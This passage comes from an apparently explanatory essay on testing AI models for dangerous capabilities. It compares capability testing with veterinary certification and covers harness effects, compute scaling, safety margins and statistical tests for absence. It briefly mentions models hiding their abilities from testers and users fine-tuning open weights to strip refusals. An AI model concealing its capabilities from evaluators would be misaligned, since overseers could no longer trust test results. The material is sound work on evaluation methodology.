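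- Scaffolds: somebody writes better software around the model, to give it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a way of managing long tasks. Such software is also called a harness.
- Computation: a user lets the model work for longer on each attempt.
- Fine-tuning: somebody trains the model a little further on a particular task.
- Data: a user connects the model to documents or databases that it did not learn from.
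- Other models: a second model checks the first one's work or does the part that it does badly.

Tools can add abilities to a model after it is tested, and the timing depends on what other people invent, publish and can afford. The closest veterinary quantity is the probability that an infection is introduced between surveys, and even that is hard to estimate.

Some of these improvements were already possible on the day of the test, but the developer didn't try them. A larger computation budget is usually one of these, and a developer can account for it by using more computation in the test. Other improvements depend on tools that nobody has built yet, so even a very careful test can't show what those tools will do.

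### A task of 20 steps

Small improvements at each step can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps, the model must get every step right, and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. If the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If somebody then releases a tool that catches some of the model's mistakes and raises its success rate at each step to 95%, that probability rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

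A developer that tested the model before the tool existed could easily have missed the ability, because 100 independent trials would produce no successes about 31% of the time. Yet a user who made 50 attempts without the tool would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. With the tool, that user would have a 74% chance of success within three attempts.

The developer could run more trials before the tool's release, and with 259 it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. But even if it measured the 1.2% success rate exactly, it could not infer from that rate alone that a tool could raise it to 36%.

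The table shows how the chance of completing a task depends on its length.

| Success at each step | 5-step task | 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 44.4% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% |

The tool that raises the success rate of each step from 80% to 95% makes the model 2.4 times as likely to complete the short task and 31 times as likely to complete the long one. A developer that measured the tool's effect only on short tasks would badly underestimate its effect on long ones.

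Testing the steps separately would give a better warning. A model that succeeds at a single step in 80 of 100 trials has some ability, and the developer could then work out what a better tool might do. Such testing requires knowing the steps, which is easier for a known weapon than for a novel one.

In real tasks, unlike in this example, a model may notice a mistake and go back, or it may build on the mistake and ruin the later steps. One difficult step can also make the whole task likely to fail. If the tool raised the success rate on 19 steps to 95% but left one at 10%, the model would complete the task only 3.8% of the time. Anthropic's argument that Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2 has roughly this form, because it depends on particular weaknesses, such as difficulty in coming up with new ideas. The argument holds only as long as nobody finds a way around those weaknesses, perhaps by having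 a person or another model supply the ideas.

Repeated attempts are not independent either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model of that name, gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Sol must have failed some of the tasks nearly every time. A user's 50 attempts at a dangerous task may therefore be much less likely to produce a success than 50 independent attempts would be, and a developer's 100 trials may provide much less evidence than 100 independent trials would.

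### How much better tools have added

There was good evidence by 2023 that cheap additions could improve a model as much as a far larger training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques and measured their effects in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique's gain is C′/C if a model trained with an amount of computation C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with a larger amount C′ does without it.

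Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some of more than 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, even though GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation.

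These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because they come from much weaker models, and developers have since built some of the techniques, such as reasoning step by step, into the models they test. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains applied only to one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with most tasks. Researchers are also more likely to publish a technique that worked, so the typical attempt to improve a model probably achieves less than the published ones.

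In an early case from cybersecurity, a single test greatly underestimated what a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

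Current models can be just as sensitive to the harness, the software around them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

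The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. The table gives the scores at four settings for how much the model reasons.

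| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run also cost slightly less, about $23,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores at the same time, so the gain from the better harness surprised nobody. With the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the problem with the harness only after the official test. Sol's score of 7.8% surprised the company because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest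 messages once the conversation grew past 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public set of games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also show a higher score with a better harness.

Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

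The better tool may come from someone other than the model's developer, since outsiders can readily try to build one. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says it reached 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The vendor reported this result itself, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

Winning these games is not dangerous, and a harness that helps a model remember a puzzle might not make it any better at biology. The results are relevant because the weights were the same in both of Astra's tests. A developer that had seen only the lower score could not have told from it how much higher the model could score.

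### How much more computation adds

AISI has measured in more detail how computation affects AI performance on hacking tasks. It counts computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

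The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million tokens would report that the model nearly always fails, even though a user who could pay for 50 million would see it succeed almost a third of the time.

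AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) later translated such results into an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. In that analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from about two hours to 14 hours. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

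The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, AISI warned that its estimates of long horizons relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had timed few people on the longest ones. But the direction of the effect is clear, and even the larger budgets may not be enough. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated networks at the limit of 100 million tokens.

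More computation does not help with everything. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets at or above the usual ones. The results differed greatly by subject:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. The study used only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.
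- On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test with an already generous budget, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points.
- On AISI's short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

AISI suggests that computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. In the hacking tests, the model learned whether it had succeeded. A real attacker often learns this too, because they either get into the target computer or don't. But somebody designing a biological weapon might have to wait weeks for a laboratory result. These findings are therefore strong evidence about hacking but weak evidence about CB-2.

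They also mostly concern improvements that a tester could have paid for at the time of the test. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The total rises quickly with many tasks and repeats, but a developer still has little excuse for testing hacking ability on a small budget. As prices fall, however, ordinary users will be able to afford token budgets that no tester would consider reasonable today.

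### How large should a safety margin be?

A developer could allow for later improvements by requiring a model to score well below the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and called it a "safety buffer". Barnett and Thiergart found the idea stated in the first safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and implied in OpenAI's.

In its simplest form, a margin is a number that the developer multiplies the measured score by. If M is the model's measured success rate, g is the largest improvement that the developer expects before it next tests the model, and T is the success rate it considers dangerous, the model passes if:

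M × g < T

Suppose the threshold T is 10% on the 20-step task. The model scores 1.2%, and the developer chooses a g of 5, so the adjusted score is about 6% and the model passes. The tool then multiplies the success rate by 31, raising it to about 37%, far above the threshold. If the developer had based its g of 5 on the 5-step task, where the same tool multiplied success by only 2.4, the margin would have seemed generous.

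Choosing g is therefore the hard part. One kind of evidence developers can use is the record of past improvements. The compute-equivalent gains from 2023 cannot serve as g directly, because five times the training computation does not mean five times the success rate. The GPT-4 Turbo case gives a ratio of success rates, about 14, but it is a single case, and the first test may have been poor.

Another kind of evidence is the curve that relates success to computation. If a model's score has stopped rising by the largest budget the developer tries, a slightly larger budget is unlikely to matter. AISI is checking when the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing, and is trying to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones. A flat curve supports a margin only for the harness that produced it. Sol's low score in the official ARC-AGI-3 test was partly due to the harness,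 and a tester who increased the budget without changing the harness might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

Evidence about one model may not apply to the next. AISI describes a recent model whose horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when its budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the best current models, the same change raised it from two hours to 14. A developer that had added a fixed margin of three hours and 20 minutes, based on the weaker model, would have expected a little over five hours. Multiplying by six would have given 12 hours, much closer but still too low. The right kind of margin depends on how improvements grow with a model's ability, and nobody knows this for the capabilities that matter most.

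Improvements can also combine. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the gain was more than 2,000. Both numbers are lower bounds, so they do not give the exact contribution of the second technique, but a margin based on the largest single improvement could be too small for two at once. Some techniques also work only in models that are large enough, so results from smaller models would not have shown their effect.

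Even if future improvements were just like past ones, the largest past improvement would be a poor limit. Suppose a developer has seen 14 improvements, the number of examples that Davidson and colleagues analysed, and sets its margin at the largest. If another 14 come from the same distribution, the largest of all 28 is equally likely to be old or new, so there is a 50% chance that at least one new improvement exceeds the margin. To reduce that chance to about 5%, the developer would need 280 comparable past improvements.

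Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have seen the best it can do. This is correct if an upper limit means a guarantee, but veterinarians do not offer guarantees either, and WOAH's 14 days is itself a margin. Experiments on infected animals show how often 14 days would be too short, whereas a developer has no equivalent set of dangerous capabilities and later inventions from which to learn how often a given g would fail.

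A margin is still much better than none, because it protects against modest improvements and gives the developer time to respond if testing with new tools continues. A developer that cannot justify any particular g can also apply safeguards as though the model already had the capability, as Anthropic does for CB-1.

### Withdrawing a certificate and withdrawing a model

A country loses its disease-free status when foot-and-mouth disease breaks out there. The authorities stop animals from moving, look for the source and kill the infected animals. They can also set up a containment zone around the outbreaks, and once WOAH approves it, the rest of the country can regain its status. If the country slaughters rather than vaccinates, the affected area can apply to recover its status three months after the authorities dispose of the last animal killed.

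A shipment that left before anyone noticed the infection may already have started an outbreak elsewhere. But cattle are large, need feeding, and cross borders with paperwork, so an importing country has a reasonable chance of finding and killing them. The mistake is expensive, but the country can usually recover from it.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers is in a similar position, because users send requests to the model but never hold its weights. OpenAI launched Astra with restrictions that make it refuse advanced hacking tasks, and said it would loosen them gradually for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's monitoring can also stop a task partway through. If someone found a scaffold that made Astra much more dangerous, OpenAI could tighten the restrictions for every user or switch the model off. But OpenAI would have to notice the problem first, and it could not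 take back any help the model had already given.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used. Anyone can download the weights, copy them and run them on a private computer. The developer can remove the files from its own website, but it has no list of the copies and no way to reach them. It cannot filter users' requests, and users can fine-tune the model to stop refusing them. The developer also loses this control if somebody steals the weights.

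Publishing a model's weights also removes an advantage that testers normally have over attackers. A developer can test a helpful-only version of its model or fine-tune it on dangerous tasks, while outside users without the weights can do neither. If the testers can't get the model to do something harmful, most attackers probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers who have the weights are on essentially the same footing as the testers. Testers may also have only a few weeks before release, while attackers can wait for years and use any tool published in the meantime.

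The margin has to be much larger for a model with public weights than for one that only its developer runs. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that somebody builds a tool that takes a particular model past a dangerous threshold. The chance of this happening within ten years is about 40%. A developer that runs the model itself and retests it every year needs a margin that lasts until the next test, and it can withdraw the model if the margin is too small. If the weights are public, the margin has to last as long as people keep copies.

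This comparison may exaggerate the danger of old models. Within ten years, far better models will probably be available, and few people would choose an old one. Defences may also improve enough to stop the attacks an old model could carry out. The argument about defences is reasonable for hacking, because software companies can repair the flaws an old model can exploit. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the human body's vulnerabilities cannot be repaired in the same way. An attacker may also prefer an old model without restrictions if the newer ones run on their developers' servers and block dangerous requests.

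## Judging one model without a population of similar cases

A veterinarian can compare a herd with thousands of others, and this helps in three ways:

- Sampling: an authority tests some animals and draws a conclusion about the rest.
- The prior probability: records from other herds show how common an infection is, and therefore how likely it was in this herd before anyone tested it.
- The design prevalence: past outbreaks show how far an infection spreads once it arrives, and therefore how low a level the survey needs to detect.

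A developer with one new model can sample its behavior by running it many times, but has much less to base a prior on than someone certifying freedom from disease. The developer also can't count on a dangerous capability becoming more common, and so easier to find, as an infection does.

### Why an infection seldom stays small

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that an authority chooses the design prevalence so that an infection, if present, would have reached at least that level. This choice is reasonable because infections spread. If one infected cow joins a herd of 200 and the number of infected animals doubles every two weeks, 16 cows, or 8% of the herd, are infected after eight weeks. A veterinarian who tests 59 cows with a perfect test has a 29.5% chance of finding the infection on the day it arrives,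 but more than a 99% chance eight weeks later.

A survey that would probably miss a single infected cow can still support a claim that the herd has none, provided the infection has had time to spread. The argument is weaker for infections that spread slowly, such as paratuberculosis.

A capability does not spread from one prompt to another. If one prompt in 100,000 gets a model to give useful help with a weapon, the share will still be one in 100,000 a year later. Users who find the prompt can spread it by posting it online, but this happens after release, so it doesn't help the tester.

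In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows an unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk often came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

This can make an average misleading. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 works half the time and the others never work. The average success rate is 0.05%, and a developer that tries 299 prompts at random, once each, has a 14% chance of seeing a success. A user who knows the right prompt needs about two attempts to succeed.

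Jones and colleagues also propose a partial substitute for contagion, a regular pattern that lets a developer predict rare cases from common ones. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the share S(ψ) that exceeds a given score roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores in its test and extends the line to estimate the score of the worst prompt among, say, 100,000.

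The researchers tested this on prompts asking how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, forecasts of the worst prompt were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

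The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, and the simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts. The experiments also used models from 2024. They mostly measured how often a model would give a particular harmful answer, which is closer to testing its refusals than to testing whether it has an ability. Still, Jones and colleagues show that a developer can learn more from failed prompts by measuring how close each came to working.

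### Trials in place of animals

In AI testing, the sampling unit is a trial, meaning one attempt by the model at one task with a given prompt, set of tools and budget. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary between attempts. Repeated trials therefore sample its behaviour much as blood tests sample a herd. If 299 independent trials all fail, the surveillance formula gives 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%.

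If a model fails all 299 tasks in a test, the upper limit this puts on its success rate applies only to the model, tools and mix of tasks tested. A veterinary authority can extend its result to animals it never tested because it has a register of farms and can sample from it at random. AI testers can't do the same because nobody has a register of all the ways to design a weapon. If they choose tasks because they are easy to write or grade, the 299 failures set no limit on the model's success rate at other tasks.

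How a developer spreads its trials over tasks also matters. Suppose a model can do one in ten of the relevant tasks and succeeds at those 20% of the time. A developer that picks ten tasks and tests the model 30 times on each has a 35% chance of seeing no success, mostly because it may pick ten tasks that the model can't do. If it tests the model once on each of 300 different tasks, the chance falls to 0.2%.

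Researchers have begun to study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski find that, for a model that has to work in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a measure of how far apart the environments are. A developer could use such a result for arithmetic, where it can describe the whole family of tasks, but would find it much harder to use for research on novel weapons.

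### Statistical tests for absence

Developers have published many results showing that a model can do something, but seldom a statistical argument that it can't. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) sets out what such an argument requires. The developer first chooses a threshold p₀, the lowest success rate it would consider dangerous. It then runs n independent trials, counts k successes, and asks whether it can conclude that the true success rate is below p₀.

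This is close to the veterinary method, with p₀ in place of the design prevalence. But a confirmed case ends a country's claim to be free of the disease, whereas a model that succeeds once may still have a success rate below 1%. To show that it does, the developer needs 473 trials with one success, compared with 299 with none.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose testing in sequence. After each trial, the developer compares how well the results so far fit a dangerous rate and a safe one, and stops once the evidence for either is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees. The developer still needs at least 299 straight failures to show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The saving comes from avoiding the longer fixed tests that allow for an occasional success.

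A developer that tests for several capabilities also has more chances to be wrong. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, a developer running ten independent tests at 95% confidence would wrongly clear at least one capability 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections the paper adapts, divides the permitted error among the tests. Each test would then need 528 failed trials instead of 299.

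Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims made from them. A hundred straight failures, for example, can rule out success rates above about 3% but are too few to rule out a rate of 1%. Developers can easily add trials where a computer runs and grades them. But even a very large test would give no assurance about a model that was concealing its ability.

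### The limits of testing alone

Engineers faced a similar problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Civil aviation rules required some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much an engineer could conclude from testing such a system without a failure.

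If the engineer has no prior belief about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. An engineer who wanted even odds of another billion hours without a failure would first have to test the system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

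If a developer with no prior belief applies this formula to AI trials, a model that has failed 299 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in the next 299. If users make 10,000 similar attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 97%. Even a success rate below 1% allows almost 100 successes in that many attempts.

The formula may be too pessimistic for some capabilities, because it gives no special weight to the possibility that the rate is exactly zero. A model without any knowledge of virology, for example, will not design a virus however many times a user asks. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that evidence of good engineering practice supports a "probability of perfection", the chance that software has no faults at all, rather than a particular failure rate. A developer might similarly argue that its model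 lacks some essential knowledge, but would need evidence beyond a count of failures.

Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini observe that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software works and judges the results correctly. A developer that runs a million automated trials has the same problem if its grader cannot recognise a dangerous answer.

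### How much the missing prior matters

If testing can't show conclusively whether a model has a capability, the conclusion depends on how likely the developer thought the capability was beforehand. The table shows how much this matters for a capability that would produce a success in 1% of trials. The middle column gives the probability that the model has the capability after a test with no successes and a surveillance sensitivity of 0.95. The last column gives the number of trials, all failures, needed to lower that probability to 1%.

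| Prior probability of the capability | Probability after a clean test | Failed trials needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.05% | none |
| 20% | 1.2% | 320 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 458 |
| 90% | 31% | 676 |

Two developers with the same negative test results could reach very different conclusions. One that initially put the probability of the capability at 1% could reasonably treat it as absent, but one that started at 90% would still have almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong if it did so.

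The last column is more encouraging, since a developer that started at 90% needs only about twice as many trials as one that started at 20%. If trials are independent and require few resources, the developer can therefore make up for a poor prior by running more.

Tests with human experts have too few trials to change the prior much. If each of the 16 participants in one of the Mythos 5.2 scenarios counted as one trial, 16 failures would lower a prior probability of 20% that the model has the dangerous capability only to 17.6%, and a prior of 90% only to 88.5%, so the conclusion would depend almost entirely on the prior.

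In a region where an infection is still common, a veterinarian can often estimate the prior from data. The *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes the STOC free model, a statistical method that uses a herd's past test results and known risk factors to estimate the probability that it is infected each month. Researchers have used it in four European countries for herds considered free from infection. Developers have no comparable set of AI models, some known to have a weapons capability and others known to lack it, so they have to estimate the prior in other ways.

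### Trends across model generations

A developer can start by estimating how capable it expects the next model to be. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single index and plots its models on it. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3), and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic could not distinguish the two statistically, and took this as evidence that Opus 5 was not a large step beyond Mythos 5, which it had already assessed.

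The index can rule out some surprises, but trends change. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the line Anthropic had fitted to its leading models from before Claude Mythos Preview, but the Mythos models and Opus 5 were above it. A developer relying on that line would have underestimated the Mythos models and Opus 5.

A general index may also hide differences between abilities. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.8. But on a forecasting task used to test AI research skills, its error was 5.68, worse than the 4.78 of the older Opus 4.7. An overall trend can therefore mispredict a specific ability, including weapons design.

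Trends can also be misleading if the tests are too easy. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats testing as a search for the most dangerous thing an AI system can do. The tests can miss an ability but cannot detect one that is absent, so the highest level of danger they detect is a lower limit on the system's true level. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r at every level, the detected level is about 1/r below the true level on average.

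If the tests have a maximum level, however, ŷ cannot rise above it. As models improve beyond that point, the shortfall grows by the full amount of each improvement, and a chart of test results would level off while the danger was still rising.

Anthropic no longer relies on its tests of AI research skills to show that a model is below the company's limit. It used to treat failure on these tasks as good evidence that a model could not meaningfully accelerate AI research, but Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of them. The loss of this evidence was not due to a mistake, but it came just as Anthropic's models became more likely to have the capability.

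### Comparison with a model already assessed

A developer can also argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one it has tested thoroughly. Anthropic made this argument when assessing Opus 5 against the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, it ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) or trials with human participants.

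Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biological tests, and sometimes slightly better, so these tests did not show that it was weaker. Anthropic based its conclusion on other evidence, including weaknesses it had noticed in how Opus 5 worked, which it illustrated with a small experiment.

In the experiment, each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to GDF-8, a muscle-regulating protein, but not to its near-identical relative, GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one attempt it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced none. Anthropic says Opus 5 got stuck repeatedly checking its own work.

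Three runs are too few to rule out chance. If exactly one run was going to succeed regardless of the model, it would have been the Mythos 5 run one time in three. Both Opus 5 runs had the same problem, which is some evidence that the model mattered. But the problem also seems fixable with a better scaffold, for example one that limits the time the model spends on checks. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not run the experiments at scale.

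The comparison is still a reasonable way to save effort when a new model is clearly weaker on every relevant test. It is riskier when the scores are level, because the developer then justifies skipping tests by judging which model is better, and those tests would best inform that judgement.

Any error in the first assessment also carries over to every model the developer compares with it. In September, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, then compared two smaller models with Opus 5.5. Small differences can add up along such a chain. If each model were 10% more capable than the last, and the developer considered 10% too small to matter, the eighth successor would be more than twice as capable as the original.

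Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar argument for engineering products that improve in small steps. The argument can work if each version stays in use long enough to build up a convincing record, and if engineers understand how a change to one part affects the others. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another that wasn't built for it. AI developers often replace a model within months, and they can't predict every effect of further training.

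### Why ten related models are not ten cases

Suppose a developer has cleared ten earlier models and later learned that it was right each time. Can it trust its methods on the eleventh? Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. If the uses are independent and equally likely to succeed, and the engineer starts with no view about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is:

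(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. That would be poor assurance for a catastrophic risk, and Littlewood and Strigini think the assumptions behind it are probably optimistic. Engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two software products are, so they cannot say whether the new one is similar enough to the old ones to be grouped with them.

Related models are not independent. Engineers sometimes ask several teams to write the same program separately, hoping the versions will fail on different inputs. Experiments found that this made systems more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder than others, so when one version failed, another was more likely to fail too.

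Models from one developer have much more in common than those programs did. They often share training data and methods, and the same people may test them with the same tasks. If none of those tasks covers a certain route to a weapon, the developer could clear ten models and make the same mistake each time. Models from different companies are less alike, but they learn from much of the same public text.

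Statisticians can estimate how much information is lost when cases resemble one another. If every pair among n cases has correlation ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. Using 1.8 instead of 10 in the previous formula lowers the probability from 92% to about 74%. The 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for dangerous capabilities.

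The developer may also never learn whether its earlier verdicts were right. Littlewood and Strigini complain that, over two decades, software engineers missed an opportunity to record how well their methods had worked. AI developers could avoid this by publishing what they concluded about each model and what users or attackers later managed to do with it.

### Expert judgement and worst-case priors

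When the records are poor, someone has to estimate the prior. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns against simply reusing data from an old system, because a new one may differ in its design, production, use and maintenance. Enough data from the new system would correct a bad prior, but engineers rarely get enough in time. The paper recommends asking experts how much they expect the changes to affect reliability. An AI developer could ask biologists what a new model can do that its predecessor could not, which is an easier question than how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon.

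Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of judgement when assessing AI research capabilities. Its most important reason for finding Opus 5 below the threshold was that its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them. Daily use covers far more varied tasks than a benchmark does. But the staff work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. There is also no equivalent of daily use for assessing weapons capabilities.

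Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, reduces how much experts have to estimate. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives this worst case for the probability that software will keep running without failure.

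The same reasoning applies to a capability. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a model's success rate on a dangerous task is at most 0.01%, and has no view about how the other 20% is distributed. The model then fails all 299 trials. In the worst case, the other 20% is all concentrated just above 1%, because that is where a dangerous model would be most likely to fail every trial. The probability that the success rate is above 1% is then about 1.3%.

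If the developer had instead spread the 20% evenly over all rates from 1% to 100%, the answer would have been 0.004%, about 300 times lower. Most of those rates are so high that the model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Spreading the probability evenly therefore assumes that a dangerous capability would probably be easy to find, so the choice is less neutral than it may look.

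Veterinarians make a similar worst-case assumption when they calculate a survey's sensitivity at the design prevalence, because any higher level of infection would be easier to detect.

The method still needs the initial 80%. A developer that could not defend any belief about the model would have to report a worst case of 100%, however many trials it ran. But the method lets everyone see and argue about the belief its conclusion depends on, which is an advantage.

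Assessors also have to consider whether trials influence one another or share a hidden cause. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerous overconfidence. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of trials overall, but each success raises the chance of success on the next trial to 50%, perhaps because similar tasks come one after another. The successes then cluster, and the chance of 299 failures in a row is about 22%, compared with 5% if the trials were independent.

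With very cautious assumptions about correlation, a long run without software failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). This is because a very long run of identical results can also suggest that the trials are not independent. If a model fails the same capability test 10,000 times, the tester should check whether a tool was broken before concluding that the model lacks the ability, because a hidden fault shared by every trial would make 10,000 failures no more informative than one.

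### Veterinarians also rely on beliefs

Veterinary priors are not always much better founded than priors about AI models, since the estimated chance that an infection enters a disease-free country is also a reasoned belief. The *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that models such as STOC free have no advantage when an infection is absent or rare, because they would only reproduce the assumptions put into them.

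Setting a prior for a new AI model differs only in degree from setting one for a disease-free country. Veterinarians can at least study outbreaks in other countries, trace how the infection got in, and ask whether the same could happen at home. AI developers have a much shorter history to draw on and, for novel weapons, no confirmed cases to study.

Veterinarians are also more likely to discover that they underestimated a risk, because an infection that has been introduced will usually spread until somebody notices it. If a developer underestimates the chance that its model has a dangerous capability, and only a few prompts reveal it, the capability will be just as hard to find a year later, unless a user comes across one of those prompts and reports it.

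## Which certification tools still work for AI models

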